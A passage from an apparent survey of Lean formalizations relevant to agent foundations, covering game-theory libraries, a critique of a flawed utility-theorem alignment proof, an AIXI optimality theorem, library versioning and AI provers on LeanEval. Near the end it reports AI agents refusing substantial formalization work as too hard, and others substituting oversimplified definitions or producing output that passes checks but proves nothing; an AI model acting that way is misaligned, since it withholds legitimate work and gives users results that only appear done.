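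Villalobos's *Discrete Game Theory* is a Lean development that uses no real numbers or probabilities. Its games record only which action is better, and a set of actions replaces a mixed strategy. An algorithm starts with all actions and removes dominated ones until it reaches an equilibrium. It removes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and nothing in matching pennies. Lean can run this algorithm, but the result doesn't specify how often a player should show heads.

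### The GameTheory library

GameTheory, by the developer elazarg, covers much more than the existence of equilibria. According to Reservoir's *Game Theory in Lean4*, its results on several kinds of equilibrium share one treatment of deviations. This works because each kind requires that no player gains by making a permitted change, though the kinds differ in what the player may change.

| Concept | What a player may change |
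|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | their own strategy |
| Correlated equilibrium | their response to each of the mediator's instructions |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | their strategy, before hearing the instruction |
| Bayesian equilibrium | their action for each private type |

A *type* is what a player privately knows or wants, such as how much a bidder values a painting.

The library also covers games played over time. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game many times. In a *stochastic game*, which is an MDP with several players, the next state depends on everyone's actions. Reservoir's *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, which describes an earlier version of the library, lists an approximate *folk theorem*. Roughly, if players are patient enough, equilibria of the repeated game can come close to any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold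 them to.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why patience matters. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 3. Both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. With discount factor γ, cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if γ ≥ 1/2.

The earlier version also has Kuhn's theorem. By this theorem, choosing a complete plan at random in advance is equivalent to tossing a coin at each move, for players who remember what they have seen and done. An agent that forgets its first move can choose at random between two plans, going left twice or going right twice, but if it tosses a coin at each move, it will sometimes go left and then right. Agent foundations also deals with forgetful agents, so the theorem's recall condition matters. The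 library's condition is weaker than the classical one. Reservoir records that this version failed to build with Lean 4.32.2, so an author who wants one of its theorems should first look for it in the rewritten library.

An optional package, built on Complexitylib and CSLib, proves that finding an exact mixed equilibrium of a two-player game with integer payoffs is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD contains search problems whose solutions must exist because a path with one known end has another end, which is also why Scarf's colourful rooms exist. The path can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. The package also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a symmetric two-player game has an equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of at least 1. A theorem about a bounded reasoner therefore shouldn't assume that the reasoner can compute an equilibrium.

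#### What the library excludes

GameTheory represents chance by assigning a probability to each individual outcome, so all of the probability must fall on countably many outcomes. Its description explicitly leaves general measurable games and probability distributions over infinite plays outside the core. A user can still define discounted payoffs step by step, as in a finite MDP. But a claim such as "with probability 1 the players eventually cooperate forever" requires the measures from Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, and GameTheory has only experimental code for infinite plays.

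The GameTheory library allows expected payoffs to be infinite. For example, it assigns +∞ to a gamble that pays 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathlib's ordinary integral would give 0, ranking the gamble below a certain payoff of 1. If a gamble's expected gains and losses are both infinite, it has no expected value and fails the equilibrium comparison.

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a second large library, with over 40,000 lines on games, auctions, voting and fair division, including its own proofs of Brouwer's and Scarf's theorems. Bei, Ma and colleagues found AI tools very effective at routine proofs but less reliable at choosing definitions that capture the intended object and suit later work. Each of these libraries defines games differently, so theorems don't transfer automatically between them.

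### The utility theorem

Game theory assumes that players maximise expected payoff. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this in the 1940s by starting from preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q. This function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

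With finitely many outcomes, the proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, tea has utility 0.7. Under the *independence* axiom, mixing two options with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better. This extends the calculation to all lotteries.

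*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof for finitely many outcomes and describes it as a foundation for AI alignment, but its formal continuity axiom has a serious mistake. The usual axiom says that if lottery p is strictly better than q, and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse. Li's version only requires p to be at least as good as q, so q can be p itself. The axiom then requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p. This contradicts the independence axiom, which implies that every such mixture is strictly worse than p because r is.

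The axioms therefore contradict each other if the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them, and a constant utility function represents that agent. Lean's kernel can accept the proof because the theorem as stated is true, but it isn't the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Requiring strict preferences in the axiom would repair the statement, and the proof would then have to treat ties separately.

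The alignment code inherits the problem. Its definition of an aligned AI includes the same axioms, so such an AI is indifferent between every outcome and a catastrophe. Correcting continuity would leave other mistakes:

- The safety condition requires that for any lottery with a chance of catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so this rules out nothing.
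- The deference condition has its order reversed. If people consider q at least as good as everything that p is at least as good as, the AI must consider p at least as good as q.
- Li doesn't prove the claim that learned reward models have rational preferences, but declares it as an axiom. The claim is false as written, because the code lets a user replace a model's preference relation with an incomplete one that still fits the data. Anyone who uses the axiom can therefore prove any statement at all.
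- A function that should extract a utility function from preferences returns 0 for every outcome.

The paper therefore offers no machine-checked guarantee about aligned AI. A stronger prover wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the formal statements don't faithfully express the intended claims. A simple test, trying to prove that an agent with utilities 0 and 1 satisfies the axioms, would have caught the first failure.

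### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the probabilities are equal.

The possible states are divided into cells for each agent, and the agent knows only which of its cells contains the true state. Common knowledge gives a set E of states that is a union of whole cells for both agents. If the first agent assigns the event probability q₁ in each of its cells in E, then the event's probability given E is q₁. The same argument with the second agent's cells gives q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

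Two agents can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree if those probabilities aren't common knowledge. In one example, states 1 to 4 are equally likely and the event is {1, 4}. The first agent's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second agent's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In state 1, their probabilities for the event are 1/2 and 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the second agent can't rule out state 3. In that state, the first agent couldn't rule out state 4, where the second agent's probability would be 1, so the probabilities aren't common knowledge.

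The earlier version of GameTheory includes the theorem. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains another proof, which the company's AxiomProver wrote and people then cleaned up. It also contains AxiomProver's proof of a version for *p-belief*, in which agents assign a claim a probability of at least p instead of knowing it.

### Games between programs

The description of GameTheory doesn't mention players that read each other's source code. The Lean projects on FairBot and similar agents cover some of these games separately, but a strategic game can also use Mathlib's programs as strategies directly. With the definitions above:

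```lean
open Nat.Partrec

def Cooperates (c d : Code) : Prop :=
  1 ∈ c.eval (Encodable.encode d)

def programGame (pd : Prop → Prop → ℝ) :
    Game Bool (fun _ => Code) where
  payoff s i :=
    pd (Cooperates (s i) (s (!i))) (Cooperates (s (!i)) (s i))
```

The two players are `true` and `false`, and `pd` gives the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. A program that doesn't halt counts as defecting. Tennenholtz's equilibrium is easy to check. If both players submit the self-recognising program c, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, c receives a different number as input and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

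The full game has infinitely many strategies, so Nash's theorem doesn't apply to it. That doesn't matter for a theorem about one particular equilibrium. An author who needs a general existence result can make the game finite by limiting program length.

### Infinite type spaces

GameTheory has Bayesian games, but it represents distributions as lists of probabilities, which are a poor fit for types that describe beliefs. Suppose two players are unsure whether a coin landed heads. As in a POMDP, a player's possible beliefs about the coin form an uncountable set. Their belief about the other player's belief is a probability measure on that set, and the next level is a measure on such measures. Economists combine all the levels into a *universal type space*. Neither GameTheory nor EconCSLib lists one. Both have auction theorems, but a type in an auction is often just a bidder's value for the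 item. Mathlib has the probability measures, kernels and conditional distributions needed to build a universal type space, so the remaining work is mainly to construct it and prove its basic lemmas.

### Players who learn about one another

GameTheory lists foundations for learning in games. In the usual theorems on this subject, each player shifts toward strategies that would have earned more in the past, without modeling the other players. If every player's average regret tends to zero, the frequencies of the profiles they play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

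Agent foundations is more concerned with players who hold beliefs about each other's policies and update them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual policies. GameTheory and EconCSLib don't list this theorem. Stating it requires a probability distribution over infinite histories with several players, which an author can build with Mathlib's `traj` by combining the players' policies into one kernel.

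The condition on priors is hard to satisfy. If Row's prior covers every computable policy, Row's best response may not be computable. If Column's prior covers the same policies, it may then assign probability 0 to Row's actual policy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that contains the players' best responses to it. *Fixed Points*, a series of exercises with examples from agent foundations, includes reflective oracles among its applications of fixed-point theorems.

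A reflective oracle has an answer probability for each of infinitely many questions, so the direct existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. harfe's Lean proof covers only finitely many dimensions, and according to LeanEval, Mathlib lacks even Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces. One could probably apply the finite-dimensional theorem to the first n questions and take a limit as n grows, much as Lyu and Li did with their grids.

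## What it takes to state one theorem about an agent

A theorem about an agent usually draws on several of these libraries. A small example is the theorem that an agent with a prior over countably many environments has an optimal policy. Researchers rely on this theorem but seldom prove it. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), cites a 2014 paper by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter for it, as does *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), which contains the result on agents that sample hypotheses.

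### The theorem on paper

Let A be a finite, non-empty set of actions and O a finite set of observations, each with a reward r(o) between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives a distribution ν(o | h, a) over the next observation for every history h and action a. The reward in round t is multiplied by a weight γₜ, where the weights γ₀, γ₁, … are non-negative and have a finite sum. The constant discount factor of the last two sections is the special case γₜ = γᵗ.

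The agent has a countable class of environments and a positive prior weight w(ν) for each, with total 1. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* treats such an agent as if it lived in the *mixture* ξ, which predicts with the posterior weights:

ξ(o | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(o | h, a), summed over all ν.

Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward after h if policy π acts in ξ. The theorem states:

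*Some policy π\* picks one definite action after each history and satisfies V^π\*(h) ≥ V^π(h) for every history h and every policy π.*

For example, suppose only two rounds count, with equal weight. The right slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6. The left machine always pays 1 in one environment and never pays in the other, and the agent gives each environment probability 1/2. Playing right twice earns 1.2 on average. Playing left first reveals the environment, so the agent can stay after a win and switch after a loss, which earns an average of 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 1.3. The optimal policy starts with the left machine, although it has the lower expected payout in the first round.

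The proof has four steps:

1. Count only the rewards before round m. This problem is finite, so we can work backwards from the last round and choose the best action at each history. Let Vₘ(h) be the resulting value.
2. The remaining rewards add at most γₘ + γₘ₊₁ + …, which tends to 0 as m grows. So Vₘ(h) converges to a limit V(h), which is the supremum of the values of all policies.
3. If t is the round after h, then V(h) is the maximum over actions a of Σ ξ(o | h, a) · (γₜ r(o) + V(hao)), summed over o. The same equation holds for Vₘ when m > t, and finite sums and maxima preserve limits.
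4. Let π\* always pick an action that attains this maximum. After n rounds of π\*, the expected reward so far plus the expected V of the new history equals V(h). The second part tends to 0, so π\* earns V(h).

Without the discounting assumption, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward in round n is n/(n + 1). Waiting one more round is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

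### The statement in Lean

Mathlib's type `PMF O` contains the discrete distributions on O. With it, the main definitions are short. A history is a list with the latest round first:

```lean
abbrev Hist (A O : Type*) := List (A × O)
abbrev Env (A O : Type*) := Hist A O → A → PMF O
abbrev Policy (A O : Type*) := Hist A O → PMF A

variable {A O ι : Type*} [Fintype A] [Fintype O]

noncomputable def rewardAt (r : O → ℝ) (μ : Env A O)
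    (π : Policy A O) : ℕ → Hist A O → ℝ
  | 0, h => ∑ a, ∑ o, (π h a * μ h a o).toReal * r o
  | n + 1, h => ∑ a, ∑ o, (π h a * μ h a o).toReal *
      rewardAt r μ π n ((a, o) :: h)

noncomputable def value (r : O → ℝ) (γ : ℕ → ℝ) (μ : Env A O)
    (π : Policy A O) (h : Hist A O) : ℝ :=
  ∑' n, γ (h.length + n) * rewardAt r μ π n h
```

`rewardAt` is the expected reward n rounds after the next one, and `value` adds these up with their weights. Given a definition `mix` of the mixture, the theorem is:

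```lean
theorem exists_optimal [Nonempty A] (r : O → ℝ) (γ : ℕ → ℝ)
    (hr : ∀ o, 0 ≤ r o ∧ r o ≤ 1)
    (hγ : ∀ t, 0 ≤ γ t) (hs : Summable γ)
    (w : PMF ι) (ν : ι → Env A O) :
    ∃ act : Hist A O → A, ∀ h (π : Policy A O),
      value r γ (mix w ν) π h ≤
        value r γ (mix w ν) (fun h => PMF.pure (act h)) h := by
  sorry
```

The index set of the class, ι, doesn't have to be countable, because the weights in `PMF ι` sum to 1 and so can be positive for only countably many environments. The assumption `hs` is necessary because Lean's `∑'` returns 0 for a series that doesn't converge, so without `hs` a policy with unlimited reward could have value 0.

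*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also divides each value by the sum of the remaining weights, so that values lie between 0 and 1, and sets the value to 0 if that sum is 0. Lean happens to follow the same convention, since it defines division by 0 to give 0. Dividing by the sum doesn't change which policy is optimal.

The definition of `mix` must cover a case that the paper version leaves out. The posterior weight of ν is w(ν) times the probability that ν gives to the observations in h, divided by the total of these products over all environments. If every environment gives those observations probability 0, this is 0 divided by 0. A `PMF` must sum to 1, so the definition needs a default for this case, such as the prior. The theorem is true for every default, but a later theorem about an agent that has seen such observations might not be.

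### The inventory

This table shows the library coverage of everything the statement and its proof use. "Nowhere" means no library's description lists the item. "Isabelle" means Isabelle has the item for an MDP, and that version carries over if the states are histories.

| Ingredient | Coverage | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite sums, limits, finite maxima | Mathlib | nothing |
| Discrete distributions | Mathlib | nothing |
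| Posterior weights | Mathlib | choose a default for impossible histories |
| Policies and environments that use the whole history | downstream | import them, or use the short versions above |
| The mixture as one environment | nowhere | define it and relate it to the weighted sum |
| Value after a history | Isabelle | define it, as above |
| Bound on rewards after round m | nowhere | compare two sums |
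| Equation for the optimal value (step 3) | Isabelle | prove it |
| Best actions form an optimal policy (step 4) | Isabelle | prove it |
| Law of the infinite history | Mathlib | nothing for this theorem |

Isabelle's theorems use a constant discount factor, so they don't directly cover weights such as 1/(t + 1)². But each missing proof is a few lines on paper and uses only finite sums and limits.

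The last row matters for the next theorem one would want. Leike's thesis also proves that if the true environment is in the class, then with probability 1 the mixture's estimate of the agent's own future reward converges to the true value. This theorem requires the measure on infinite histories that Marion built, and its proof uses a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on when two forecasters' opinions merge.

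### From the mixture to AIXI

AIXI is the agent above with a particular class of environments and a particular prior. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The prior gives each environment ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI follows an optimal policy for the resulting mixture. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a LessWrong series, argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for the field, and that researchers should state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously inside that theory.

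**Semimeasures that depend on actions.** Programs can stop producing output, so AIXI's environments are semimeasures, as in Solomonoff induction, but with actions as inputs. Two Lean definitions cover them:

```lean
structure EnvSemimeasure (A O : Type*) [Fintype O] where
  m : List (A × O) → ENNReal
  start : m [] ≤ 1
  split : ∀ h a, ∑ o, m ((a, o) :: h) ≤ m h

def LowerSemicomputable {A O : Type*} [Primcodable A]
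    [Primcodable O] (m : List (A × O) → ENNReal) : Prop :=
  ∃ g : List (A × O) → ℕ → ℕ, Computable₂ g ∧
    ∀ h, m h = ⨆ k, (g h k : ENNReal) / 2 ^ k
```

Here `m h` is the probability of the observations in `h` if the agent takes the actions in `h`. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) instead gives the environment the infinite sequence of actions and requires it to be *chronological*, meaning that observations up to time t don't depend on later actions. The Lean version satisfies this condition automatically, because `m` never receives later actions.

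**Listing the environments.** An author can define K(ν) as the smallest prefix complexity among programs that approximate ν from below. Two environments never share such a program, so by Kraft's inequality the weights 2^(-K(ν)) sum to at most 1, and dividing them by their total gives a prior. No program can compute this prior, but it is enough to prove that an optimal policy exists.

Showing that a program can approximate AIXI's mixture from below takes more work, because that program has to list all the environments. It can list all programs that output lower bounds, but some of these don't describe a semimeasure, and no test can find all the faulty ones. The usual solution is to store accepted bounds and raise one only if every `split` inequality still holds. Each program, faulty or not, then produces a semimeasure. To keep this check from blocking correct programs, one multiplies their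 bounds by a factor that stays below 1 and tends to 1. The accepted bound for h then eventually becomes large enough to allow the bounds on its continuations.

Milovanov's library doesn't cover actions, so somebody would have to redo this construction for environments, with the existing proofs as a model.

**Missing probability.** Our theorem requires each environment's probabilities for the next observation to sum to 1, but a semimeasure's may sum to less. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) suggests reading the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends. In Lean, one can replace `O` with `Option O`, which adds a value `none`, and use `none` to mean that the environment has ended. Then `none` receives the missing probability, and only `none` can follow it.

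One could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, but the result would then depend on whether we rescale before or after mixing the environments. Suppose one environment always produces 0, and another, equally likely, produces 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stops. The probability that the next observation is 1 is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, if we mix first, and 1/2 if we rescale first. With the stopping symbol, both orders give the same result. A Lean author can therefore complete each environment separately and apply `exists_optimal` to AIXI without changing the theorem's proof.

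A formalization also has to assign a reward to `none`, usually 0. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the environment, action b always gives 0.6, and only the next reward counts. The agent prefers b because its expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a. Now subtract 1 from every reward but keep 0 for stopping. The expected reward is then 0 for a and −0.4 for b, so the agent prefers a. Shifting all rewards is harmless if the environment is a true probability measure, as Leike's thesis notes. A theorem about AIXI should therefore fix the range of rewards and the reward for stopping.

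No single method of handling environments that may stop suits every agent. The thesis gives the example of an agent that seeks high-entropy observations. Action α would reveal which of two environments is real, but with probability 0.9 the environment stops first. Action β reveals nothing and ends the environment with probability 0.5. Without correction, the entropies are 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent picks β and learns nothing. Counting the stop as an observation gives 0.57 and 1, so the agent still picks β. Rescaling the observation probabilities to sum to 1 gives 1 and 0, so the agent picks α.

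Adding `none` also weakens computability. The probability of stopping is one minus the sum of the other probabilities, so lower bounds on those give only an upper bound on it. This doesn't affect the existence of an optimal policy, but theorems about how computable AIXI is should use the original semimeasure.

"AIXI" is a family of agents, because K depends on the choice of universal machine and several actions may tie for best. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI eventually acts optimally in any computable environment, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this is false for some universal priors. The definitions above would also work for newer agents, such as the one in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which applies universal induction to the future rewards of its actions and never models its environment.

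### Joining libraries

Lean's libraries have at least three types that can represent the distribution of a coin flip: Mathlib's `Measure`, its `PMF`, and MDPLib's `Findist`, which requires finitely many outcomes. On paper these are the same object, but in Lean a theorem about one doesn't apply to another until someone proves a connection.

New projects keep adding types to the list. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), a learning theory paper with a Lean formalization, uses its own weight functions on finite sets and writes expectations as finite sums. This was enough to check one of its main theorems completely, so the choice was reasonable for that project, but the next author has one more type to connect.

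Mathlib already converts between `PMF` and `Measure`. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* also lists a conversion from `Findist`, but it leads to Mathlib's theory of convex combinations instead of its measures. An author who wants to use an MDPLib distribution with Mathlib's infinite histories needs another lemma. Here is a sketch, with a simplified version of MDPLib's type:

```lean
structure FinDist (Ω : Type*) [Fintype Ω] where
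  p : Ω → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ i, 0 ≤ p i
  total : ∑ i, p i = 1

noncomputable def FinDist.toPMF {Ω : Type*} [Fintype Ω]
    (P : FinDist Ω) : PMF Ω :=
  PMF.ofFintype (fun i => ENNReal.ofReal (P.p i)) (by sorry)

theorem FinDist.integral_eq {Ω : Type*} [Fintype Ω]
    [MeasurableSpace Ω] [MeasurableSingletonClass Ω]
    (P : FinDist Ω) (f : Ω → ℝ) :
    ∫ i, f i ∂(P.toPMF.toMeasure) = ∑ i, P.p i * f i := by
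  sorry
```

The theorem equates Mathlib's integral with the finite sum that MDPLib uses for expectations. Both gaps are routine to fill. The first requires proving that the converted weights still sum to 1, which uses `nonneg` because `ENNReal.ofReal` turns negative numbers into 0. The second requires rewriting the integral as a finite sum with a Mathlib lemma, then converting each weight back to a real number.

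Other bridging proofs are longer. To combine `exists_optimal` with a theorem about infinite histories, one must show that `rewardAt` equals the expected reward under Mathlib's measure on those histories. Zhang needed about 1,000 lines to prove a similar fact about Markov chains. Some types can't be converted in the direction one needs. For example, a prior over infinitely many environments can't be expressed as a `Findist`.

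#### Versions

Most Lean projects specify exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, so an author who combines two libraries may first have to update one to match the other.

*Lean Pool* has measured how often an update breaks something. Its maintainers took the archived projects at each update and compiled them, unchanged, with the new versions:

| Update of Lean | Projects | Failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
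| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

Even a small change in version number can break a project. Moving from a release candidate of 4.34.0 to the final release broke half the projects. Moving to an earlier version can also fail. *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean*, a repository that aims to prove that a fixed choice of action in each state can be optimal, compiles with Lean 4.25.2 and two later versions but not with a release candidate of 4.25.0.

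In *Lean Pool*, AI agents repair projects that break after each update, though the move to version 4.34.0 needed further fixes after their first attempt. Putting every agent-foundations library in such an archive would solve most of the version problem. But Lean Pool accepts only complete formalizations of named, known results, so a file that defines environments and values but leaves its theorems as `sorry` wouldn't qualify.

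AIXI is an easy case because its definition needs only one downstream library, so an author can adopt the version that Milovanov's library uses. Theories that need two or three downstream libraries are harder.

### Existing Lean work on named theories

Nobody appears to have published Lean statements or proofs about AIXI, logical induction, reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism or quantilizers. The next table gives the closest Lean work for each theory and the first definition an author would have to add.

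| Theory | Closest Lean work | First missing definition |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Solomonoff induction | semimeasures that depend on actions |
| Logical induction | provability in arithmetic, polynomial time | traders and their strategies |
| Reflective oracles | programs with ordinary oracles | programs that flip coins and get random answers |
| Infra-Bayesianism | kernels and histories | value in the worst of a set of environments |
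| Quantilizers | quantiles in MDPLib | the quantilizer itself |

The last row concerns a bound on quantilizers that apparently nobody has formalized, although Mathlib already has everything needed to state and prove it for finitely many actions. Suppose a quantilizer samples actions from the best 5% of some base distribution. It then takes each action with at most 20 times the base probability, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 20 times as high as under the base distribution.

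Logical induction is at the other extreme. A Lean version would combine a library of formal logic, a library that covers polynomial time, and Brouwer's theorem, which the existence proof uses to set the prices. *Logical Induction* (2016) also defines traders who bet against the reasoner, and one of its proofs converts a trader for one market into a trader for another by replacing the price symbols inside its strategy. A strategy in Lean should therefore be an expression that can be rewritten, like Mathlib's `Code`, and not merely a function from prices to trades.

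*Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of posts, deals with agents whose hypothesis class doesn't contain the true environment. The agent uses sets of probability distributions and judges a policy by its worst case across the set. If all it knows about a coin is that heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4. A newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, covers environments, histories, policies and Bayesian mixtures before generalising them, so this theory would also use most of the inventory above.

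#### A question of Kosoy's

Lean contains the answer to a question from Vanessa Kosoy's work on fast predictors for sequences with hidden patterns. A *zipline program* builds a word by interleaving smaller words, so that abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. An *arithmetic repetition system* copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later ones. Kosoy has a fast predictor that does well on words with a small repetition system. She proved that for a word of length n, the smallest repetition system is larger than the smallest zipline program by at most a factor of order n^(1/3), and asked whether that bound is tight.

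Mayer (2026) proved in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* that the factor is at most 2n^(1/4) and that no smaller exponent works. For a word of 100 million letters, this lowers the bound from about 2,100 to 200. The factor still grows too fast for this approach to give Kosoy's predictor a good guarantee for zipline programs.

AI agents found the constructions and proofs and wrote the Lean code. Mayer chose the question and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The code covers nearly everything the paper proves but few of the results the paper cites, so Lean hasn't checked the mistake bound for Kosoy's predictor.

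This result fits the bottleneck claim well, because AI systems settled a precise question whose definitions need only words, finite graphs and arithmetic. But it is an unusually convenient case, since the question involves no agent, environment or reward.

#### Partial formalizations

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with a Lean project that checks some of its statements. One checked example is a process that changes its answer at most once, although no program of the baseline kind can bound when it will settle. The project has yet to formalize the standard representation of oracle machines and the relativized limit lemma. Mathlib lacks the part of oracle computability that includes both, and this gap has held up the paper's formalization.

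*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is further along. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge with limited time. The project has a Lean proof that the main protocol in a 2023 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras is correct when the systems can consult a random oracle.

#### Agents that predict one another

The main theorem of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder target. Under this theorem, there are limit-computable strategies that, in any computable game with several players, become approximate best responses to one another with probability tending to 1, even if the players don't know the game. The players share a reflective oracle. For each program and input, the oracle's answers correspond to probabilities that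 sum to 1 and are at least as high as the program's own, so no stopping symbol is needed to account for lost probability. Completing every program in this way gives a list of exactly the strategies that the players consider. A Lean version would need randomised programs with oracle access, the existence of a limit-computable reflective oracle, values for several players, and the convergence theorem for agents that sample hypotheses. It should follow the 2025 paper rather than the 2016 one by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, because Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper didn't correctly formulate or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

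## How quickly AI provers can build missing libraries

AIXI, logical induction, reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism and quantilizers each lack at least one Lean definition. How much this slows research depends on how fast someone can write the missing definitions. AI systems began writing entire libraries in 2026.

### The case for infrastructure as the constraint

*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that translating a single statement into Lean looks easy only where people have already built the theory around it. Its example is Euclidean geometry. The bottom layer has points, relations such as "on the same side of a line", and axioms for them. The next layer defines angles and triangles, and a third adds notation, routine lemmas and tactics. The top layer consists of theorems about triangles, which can be stated and proved only once the lower layers exist.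 The best method the paper cites translates 71.4% of the top layer's statements correctly, but people wrote the lower layers by hand. Min and colleagues knew of no method that attempted to produce those layers.

Formalization goes much faster when the underlying theory is already in the library. The Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, is a single statement, yet its formalization took 11 years because the team had to build the supporting definitions and lemmas from scratch. The Liquid Tensor Experiment took a year and a half in Lean and had to formalize large parts of a new field, condensed mathematics, before it could state its target theorem. People also needed a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, but the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a stronger version in three weeks, relying mostly on analysis and number theory already in Mathlib. A researcher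 with a conjecture about reflective oracles is closer to the Kepler team's position, because much of the supporting theory has yet to be formalized.

AI agents also handle missing theory badly. Rammal and colleagues, whose agents formalize textbooks, describe "infrastructure panic", in which agents that need to build something substantial, such as differential forms on manifolds, often refuse and argue that the task is too hard. Other agents replace a difficult object with an oversimplified definition, and every later theorem about the object relies on that flawed definition. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a run of another system, LeanMarathon, that needed theory Mathlib lacked. The output passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.

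If this is typical, a missing library delays a prover and also makes its output less trustworthy, because the prover has to write its own definitions, which determine what its theorem means.

### Nash's theorem as a test

Nash's theorem is one of the LeanEval problems that AI systems compete to solve. According to LeanEval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, Mathlib had no game theory and no proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash's proof relies on. If a simple version of the infrastructure claim were true, provers would fail on this problem.

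Four systems solved it between 25 May and 2 June 2026. ByteDance's Seed Prover was first, followed by Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover, Harmonic's Aristotle and an unnamed "stealth model".

The competition's rules partly settle whether these systems proved Brouwer's theorem themselves. A submission must include any helper code it needs that isn't in Mathlib. LeanEval also copies only the submission's own proof files into a clean version of the problem and ignores any change to the list of imported packages. Solvers therefore could not import an existing Lean package containing Brouwer's theorem, and each submission had to include a complete proof of the theorem or of whatever the solver used in its place.

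However, the rules don't specify who must have written that code. Lyu announced a public Lean proof of Brouwer's theorem in September 2025. Later that month, Morrison (2025) opened a discussion titled *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)* about a newly announced Lean proof of Nash's theorem itself, although LeanEval's note on the problem reports that nobody had found one. A prover could have copied such code or been trained on it.

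Seed Prover's other results make it less likely that it copied. By about 1 June it had also proved Brouwer's, Kakutani's and Schauder's theorems as separate problems, and LeanEval labels all three "automatically proved". Schauder's theorem covers infinite-dimensional spaces, so Seed Prover can't have taken it directly from a proof of Brouwer's. Schauder's theorem is also close to what the existence proof for reflective oracles needs. The other three systems may have worked in the same way, but their Nash submissions alone don't establish that.

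The problem came with definitions of a game and an equilibrium, so the provers did not have to write them. This is by design, since LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* asks for problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup, and prefers theorems with a published proof. The Nash result is therefore good evidence that provers can supply missing lemmas, even deep ones, once a person has written a page of definitions and a textbook explains the proof. It is no evidence about theories that need many pages of definitions.

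### Harder theorems and missing definitions

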